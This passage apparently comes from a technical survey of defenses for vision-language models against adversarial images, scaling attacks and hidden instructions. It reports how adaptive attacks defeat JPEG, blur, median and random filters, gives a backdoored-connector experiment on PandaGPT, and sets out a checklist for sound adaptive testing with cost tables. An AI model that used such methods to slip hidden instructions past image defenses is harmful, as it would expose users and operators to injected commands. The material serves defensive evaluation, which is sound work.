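Attackers can also increase their advantage by submitting a larger image. In a test on portraits with 20,000 queries, the success rate rose from 18% without using the resizer to 86% at β = 3 and 100% at β = 5. On Tencent's commercial image service, using the resizer raised the success rate from 22% to 52% after 3,000 queries, which cost $1.18 per image.

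These experiments all used classifiers and image-labeling services. A VLM gives longer and more varied answers, which makes it harder to tell whether a small change brought the attack closer to success. But the median is calculated the same way for any model, so a VLM behind OpenCV's bilinear scaling and a median filter would have the same gap in its protection.

### Tests on vision-language models

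Many recent papers test filters on VLMs with attacks that were not designed to beat them, but such tests can still show that a defense fails. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), an attack designed to transfer between models had an average ASR of 69% on six commercial models across six filters and purifiers. The ASR was 80% with JPEG compression at quality 75 and 59% with DISCO, a defense that tries to remove the perturbation from the image. An attacker who knew about these defenses could do at least as well.

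When a filter stops such an attack, that is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this knowledge makes in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tried to make PandaGPT, an open model that accepts images, output a fixed phrase. For the adaptive version of the attack, they included the filter in the optimization, using a smooth approximation of JPEG compression, exact gradients for blur, and a stand-in for the rounding of brightness values.

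| Filter | ASR, filter not considered | ASR, filter included |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 0% | 93% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 0% | 82.5% |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 0.5 | 29.5% | 98% |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 1.5 | 0% | 97% |
| 32 brightness levels | 82% | 98.8% |
| 16 brightness levels | 0% | 99% |

Several of these filters would have appeared perfect in a test with existing attack images. Against an attacker who knew about them, they lowered the attack success rate by at most about 16 percentage points, from roughly 99% without a defense.

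The experiment overstates the danger to an ordinary VLM, though. The attacker had already tampered with the connector, the small network that passes image features to the language model, so that a particular region of features triggered the phrase. Reaching that region is easier than forcing an arbitrary answer. The attacker could also change each color value by up to 32 levels, twice the limit in the CrossMPI and FRA-Attack tests.

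#### JPEG compression on a robot

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, found that JPEG compression kept more of its effectiveness. They attacked π₀, a robot controller built on a vision-language model, in simulated tasks such as picking up a bowl. A patch covering about 2% of the robot's wrist-camera view made π₀ fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 2%. When Tae and Lee optimized the patch with the compression included, the ASR rose to 28.7%.

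The adaptive rate is 14 times the first one, so the original test was badly misleading. But about 70% of the protected tasks still succeeded, while the same JPEG quality did almost nothing for PandaGPT in the test by Wang and colleagues. This may be because the robot attack used one small patch for every scene, whereas the attack on PandaGPT could change the whole picture and fit the change to each image.

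The robot result supports the general point that JPEG compression can seem to protect VLMs much better than it does until someone optimizes through it. It doesn't provide a success rate for VLMs, because making a robot fail in any way is easier than making a model follow a particular instruction, and the patch did not rely on resizing. The 28.7% also comes from only one optimization method. The tuned random defense lost most of its apparent robustness when researchers changed the optimizer and the score, and the same could happen here.

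#### When averaging is not enough

An attack that uses expectation over transformation (EOT) is adaptive only if it averages over the transformations the defense uses. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared attacks with and without averaging over random transformations. For M-Attack, an existing method that optimizes images on stand-in models, the average success rate was 38% under JPEG compression and 35% under Gaussian blur, with or without the averaging. Even when an attacker averages over the right transformations, relying on stand-in models may limit the benefit.

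Purifiers that rebuild the image with a diffusion model, which generates images from noise, are harder to evaluate. They combine long calculations with random noise, so a basic attack is likely to fail for reasons unrelated to real protection. PixelDefend's designers had dismissed an attack through the whole system as too difficult before BPDA made one possible. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) introduces a diffusion purifier for VLMs that looks for the smallest amount of processing that removes the perturbation. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* includes DiffPure, an earlier diffusion purifier, among the defenses its analysis applies to.

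### What a sound adaptive test includes

Failed attacks never prove that a defense works, but evaluators can make them much more informative.

Anyone testing a defense against an informed attacker first has to state what the attacker knows and may change. For a VLM behind a filter, it is reasonable to assume the attacker knows the resizer, the filter and the range of any random settings, since attackers have repeatedly inferred such details from a system's outputs. The designers should finish the defense before anyone builds the attack. If they change the defense afterward, they need a new attack.

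Tests should run the attack through the whole system, from the uploaded file to the model's answer. Testing the filter and the model separately would have missed the weakness in the median filter. For resizing, the attacker should also be able to choose the upload size and use either a complete picture or a small perturbation as the payload. If the defense is supposed to make hidden content visible, people have to look at the images.

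Evaluators should use exact gradients where they exist and otherwise try several approximations, because any one approximation may fail for reasons specific to it. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress images, uses four adaptive attacks, including one that ignores the compression when calculating gradients and one that imitates it with a trained network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) likewise concludes that subtle differences in implementation can decide whether an attack works.

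Athalye and colleagues list several checks that reveal a broken search:

- With no limit on the change, the attack should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the whole image.
- A larger limit should lead to more successes.
- An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step.
- An attack that uses the model's gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't.
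- Random guessing should not find working images where the gradient-based search finds none.

SmoothVLM's designers stopped their adaptive attack after 8,000 steps without success. A useful check would be to repeat the attack with a patch as large as the whole image. If it still failed, the fault would lie in the attack's search.

Computing time matters for the same reason. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense isn't more robust just because each attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The improved attack on random transformations needed more than 1,000 steps before its results leveled off, while the attacker in the ScaleGuard test had only one round of retraining.

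Evaluations of random defenses also need to report two attack success rates, one for a single attempt and one for repeated attempts. An attack that passes the strict ten-out-of-ten rule is reliable, but neither that rule nor an average over random runs measures the risk from an attacker who keeps retrying the same image.

Automated attacks may not be enough to test a defense, even when they follow all of these rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. In one comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of existing attacks succeeded in none. Those defenses deal with text, but a VLM that reads an instruction in an image passes it to the same kind of language model. An evaluation should therefore include people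 who try to write instructions that get past the defense.

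## What do the defenses cost in accuracy and computing?

Most images that a service receives are harmless, so the main drawbacks of a defense for users are wrong answers about ordinary images and slower or more expensive responses. Security studies often omit these drawbacks, as the comparison of defenses against CrossMPI did. The available figures come from different models and tasks, and many measure the effects of natural image damage rather than those of a defense.

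### Filters in front of a classifier

Quiring and colleagues provide the clearest measurements for scaling filters. They applied the median and random filters to unmodified ImageNet photographs and checked how often the classifier VGG19 kept its original prediction.

| Resizer behind the filter | Median filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | 99.0–99.6% | 89.1–90.4% |
| Bilinear (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 98.9–99.4% | 97.7–98.0% |
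| Bicubic (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 99.2–99.4% | 92.0–93.4% |

The random filter does worst with nearest-neighbor scaling, probably because that method copies the filter's randomly chosen pixels unchanged. Bilinear scaling blends several of them, which cancels some of the noise.

On a server processor, both filters took much longer than plain nearest-neighbor scaling but were almost ten times as fast as one pass through VGG19. The median filter slows down as images get larger because its window grows from 64 pixels at β = 4 to 400 at β = 10. Most VLMs do far more computation per image than VGG19, so the filter should take up a smaller share of the total processing time, unless the model runs on much faster hardware than the filter.

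The study gives no clean-image accuracy for area scaling, so it doesn't show how much the blur costs.

### Loss from shrinking and loss from filtering

Any resizer destroys detail when it shrinks an image, so the filter causes only part of the loss. When a white page with a black line one pixel wide is shrunk at β = 4, nearest-neighbor scaling copies the line at full contrast in one position out of four and misses it in the other three. Area scaling always keeps the line, but as a light grey (191 against a background of 255). Neither method can show two such lines three pixels apart as separate lines, because the output has too few pixels.

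Low resolution alone greatly reduces accuracy on images that contain text. *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 47.9 on five text-rich benchmarks with 98 visual tokens per view, and 81.8 with 392. Four times as many tokens correspond to roughly twice the width and height.

*MM-OptBench* (2026) shows the image size at which accuracy begins to fall on another task, building mathematical optimization models from problems that include images. It tested three VLMs on 780 problems at five image sizes.

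| Image scale | β | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 16.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 15.6% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 11.0% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.4% |

Mild shrinking made almost no difference, but at β = 5 the models lost 85% of their original accuracy. How much shrinking they tolerate depends on how small the text is to begin with. In *Text or Pixels?* (2025), models read nearly all the text in less crowded images, but accuracy fell substantially when an image of 600 × 1,000 pixels held 3,000 tokens of text. At that density, each token gets 200 pixels, equivalent to a square about 14 pixels wide.

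To isolate the effect of correct filtering, a study must compare the same scaling method at the same output size, with and without a kernel that widens in proportion to β. Few studies have done this. In Lohn's experiment on photographs, turning on antialiasing lowered InceptionV3's clean accuracy by about two points. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) found a smaller difference for a vision transformer, a type of network that many VLMs use as their encoder. Its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.9% with bilinear scaling and stayed at 79.1% with bicubic. The vision transformer results are weak evidence because the images were grey-scale renderings of time series, and antialiasing has no effect on any that the software enlarged.

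Nobody appears to have run this comparison on a VLM reading documents. Based on existing figures, the extra loss is probably about two points or less, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B lost 34 points when its token budget fell to a quarter. Models whose image processors run on Pillow already use a wide kernel, so correct filtering adds no further accuracy loss or computation for them.

### Blur, compression and small text

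Defenders also use blur and JPEG compression against adversarial perturbations. These filters remove detail beyond what resizing removes, and how much this matters depends on the task.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open VLMs on MMBench, a set of general questions about pictures. The models mostly tolerated compression and noise. Mild glass blur, which shuffles neighboring pixels as well as smoothing them, lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Moving pixels slightly can therefore reduce accuracy more than a change that looks much worse to a person.

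Some benchmarks can barely measure how much a filter harms accuracy. When Saxena and colleagues removed the image, accuracy fell by 44 to 51 points on MMBench but by only 7 to 17 on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge and reasoning. A developer who tested a filter only on MMMU-Pro could conclude that it did almost no harm.

Text is more fragile. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested six VLMs on 100 questions that required reading text in an image and reasoning about it. They adjusted each kind of damage to the same four levels of perceptual difference from the original, so the average losses can be roughly compared across kinds of damage.

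| Damage to the image | Average share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation (shrinking, then enlarging) | 46% |
| Glass blur | 45% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Defocus blur | 27% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |

Pixelation made characters unrecognizable so quickly that Cheng and colleagues left it out of their main benchmark. In that benchmark's worst condition, 18 systems kept an average of 83% of their clean accuracy on documents, receipts and similar images, but only 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Displaced color channels caused much of this gap, so it doesn't prove that blur harms charts more than documents.

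A filter's effect on one model does little to predict its effect on another, and the most accurate models can lose the most accuracy. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models recognize typography, such as fonts. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on clean images, at 66.7%, but lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% in every condition, while mild compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%.

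Users may not notice the loss of accuracy. *Losing the Plot* (2025) found that models often flagged blurred charts as poor quality and requested better ones. Under JPEG compression, pixelation or noise, they seldom flagged a problem and frequently answered even when people could no longer make out the chart.

Compression harms performance less when the task doesn't involve small print. Tae and Lee reported that, with no attack present, the simulated robot completed 87% to 98% of its tasks without compression and 71% to 100% across JPEG qualities from 95 down to 10.

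### Noise and purification

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of adding noise in *Leave My Images Alone*. The study reverses the usual roles. The owner of a photograph adds a perturbation of at most 8 grey levels per color value, which makes a VLM refuse to answer questions about the photograph. Someone who wants to analyze it then tries to remove the perturbation.

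The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 on 100 questions from VQAv2, a collection of questions about everyday photographs. They also tried the diffusion purifier DiffPure.

| Processing | Refusals on perturbed images | Accuracy on clean images | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 90% | 92% | none |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02 | near 0% | about 80% | not reported |
| DiffPure, one step | under 20% | 82% | 8.0% |
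| DiffPure, two steps | near 0% | 78% | 13.1% |

A noise level of 0.02, only about 5 grey levels, reduced correct answers by about 12 out of 100. With so few questions, the true loss could be several points larger or smaller. The benefit is also less certain than it looks, because the perturbation's designers had not optimized it to survive noise.

Certificates need much stronger noise than σ = 0.02, which could certify a radius of at most 0.08 even with 100,000 noisy copies. The ImageNet certificates used σ = 0.25 to 1.00, about 12 to 50 times as strong. Cohen and colleagues partly compensated for the noise by training their classifiers on noisy images, which a developer who uses a finished VLM can't easily do. Seferis and colleagues checked only whether LLaVA 1.6's answers under noise were harmless, so it is unknown how much the noise needed for a certificate would reduce accuracy on ordinary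 visual questions.

### Small random changes

Random resizing and padding lowered the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' classifiers on clean photographs by 0.7 to 2.7 points. For VLMs, the closest measurement is in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), which counted how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer after small changes that leave an image's content intact. DocVQA contains questions about documents, and TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs.

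| Change | Answers changed, DocVQA | Answers changed, TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 7% | 12% |
| Padding or cropping by up to 16 pixels | 8% | 13% |
| Shrinking to 90%, then padding to the old size | 9% | 15% |
| Shrinking to 90% | 10% | 16% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave different answers 6% to 8% of the time under the same kinds of image changes, on a different set of questions about natural images. These figures don't measure lost accuracy, because a different answer isn't always a worse one. They show that even a model that accepts images of many sizes can be sensitive to a small change in size. With a random defense, a user who submits the same receipt twice may also get two different totals.

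### Model calls and image tokens

Filtering, randomly resizing or JPEG-compressing an image still requires only one model call, while defenses that compare several answers require several. SmoothVLM with five copies needs five answers plus the computation for the judge, and the version of DPS described earlier needs at least four answers.

ScaleGuard examines ten views of every image, one large and nine small. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how long this takes or how the detector affects accuracy on ordinary tasks. The nine small views together contain about as many pixels as the large one, so processing each view at its own size would roughly double the number of image tokens. In their tests of attacks, however, the researchers enlarged the 64-pixel images back to 512 pixels before the model received them. If ScaleGuard did the same with its small views, it would use ten times as many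 image tokens. In both cases, the model also has to write out the text it finds in every view.

Certificates require far more computing. Seferis and colleagues needed about 1.6 seconds on four data-center processors for any number of noisy copies up to 50, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take more than six minutes and 100,000 about an hour. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 reduced certified accuracy (the share of inputs with a correct answer and a large enough radius) by about 15%.

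The first 50 copies appear to take no extra time because the processors can answer them in parallel. Seferis and colleagues point out that this may not hold for a commercial service, which fills the same capacity with other users' requests. At Gemma 4's largest setting of 1,120 tokens per image, 100 copies also use 112,000 image tokens for a single question, and the oracle then has to sort 100 answers.

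### Keeping images large or refusing them

Avoiding downscaling is the only defense in this comparison that tends to improve accuracy, because the model receives more detail, but it also uses more tokens. *Loud and Clear* (2026), a study of document questions with budgets from 1,000 to 64,000 image tokens, notes that the number of tokens grows roughly with the area of the image. Doubling the width and height therefore requires about four times as many tokens. For the 4K screenshot in the first section, gpt-6-astra's default setting keeps about 3.3 times as many pixels as its high-detail setting and 56 times as many as its low-detail setting.

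This extra computation is easiest to justify for documents and screenshots, where the added detail often contains the answer. For a photograph of a dog, most of the additional tokens would only protect against scaling attacks.

Zooming in on part of the image keeps small text readable with less computing. LookZoom, the method in *Zoom Where the Answer Looks*, picks the region that matters for the question and encodes it again at a higher resolution within the same token budget. At 98 tokens per view, it scored 20 to 24 points higher than zooming guided by the model's attention. But the crop goes through its own resizing step, so a filter or preview would have to cover that step too.

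Refusing large images takes almost no computing, but it leaves users to shrink the images themselves. Someone who shrinks a scanned contract before uploading it loses the same small print. How many legitimate uploads a given limit would block depends on the product, and there appear to be no published figures.

The table uses "unmeasured" where no published figure for a VLM appears to exist. Costs in points are losses of accuracy on clean images.

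| Defense | Attack family covered | Accuracy cost on clean images | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area scaling or another wide kernel | Scaling attacks | About 2 points with antialiasing (InceptionV3, photographs); VLM unmeasured | One model call; slower resizing |
| Median filter | Scaling attacks with a complete picture; small perturbations only in part | About 1% of predictions change (VGG19, photographs); VLM unmeasured | One call; filter takes just over a tenth of a VGG19 pass |
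| Random filter | Scaling attacks | 2–11% of predictions change (VGG19, photographs); VLM unmeasured | One call; faster than the median filter |
| Random resizing and padding | Perturbations not designed for it | 0.7–2.7 points (classifiers, photographs); VLM accuracy unmeasured, but similar changes alter 7–16% of answers about text (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | One call |
| JPEG compression | Some perturbations not designed for it | From a loss of 10 points (Gemini 3 Flash) to a gain of 8 (GPT-5.2), typography | One call |
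| Blur | Some perturbations not designed for it | 17 points (Gemini 3 Flash, typography) | One call |
| Gaussian noise, one copy, σ = 0.02 | Perturbations not designed for it | About 12 points (LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2) | One call |
| DiffPure | Perturbations not designed for it | 10–14 points (LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2) | 8–13% more time |
| SmoothVLM | Adversarial patches and some other perturbations | 5–33% of the context lost (LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT4); answer accuracy unmeasured | Five calls or more, plus a judge |
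| Certificate | Any change smaller than the radius | Unmeasured | 100 to 10,000 calls or more, plus an oracle |
| ScaleGuard | Scale-dependent images | 0 of 110 clean images rejected; task accuracy unmeasured | Ten views; time unmeasured |
| No downscaling | Scaling attacks and scale-dependent images | None; text becomes easier to read | Tokens grow with image area |
| Refusing large images | Scaling attacks and scale-dependent images | Share of legitimate uploads blocked: unmeasured | Almost none |
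| Preview of the model's input | Scaling attacks and scale-dependent images | None; users' time unmeasured | No extra calls |
| Confirmation before sensitive actions | Any hidden instruction that triggers one | None; users' time unmeasured | No extra calls |
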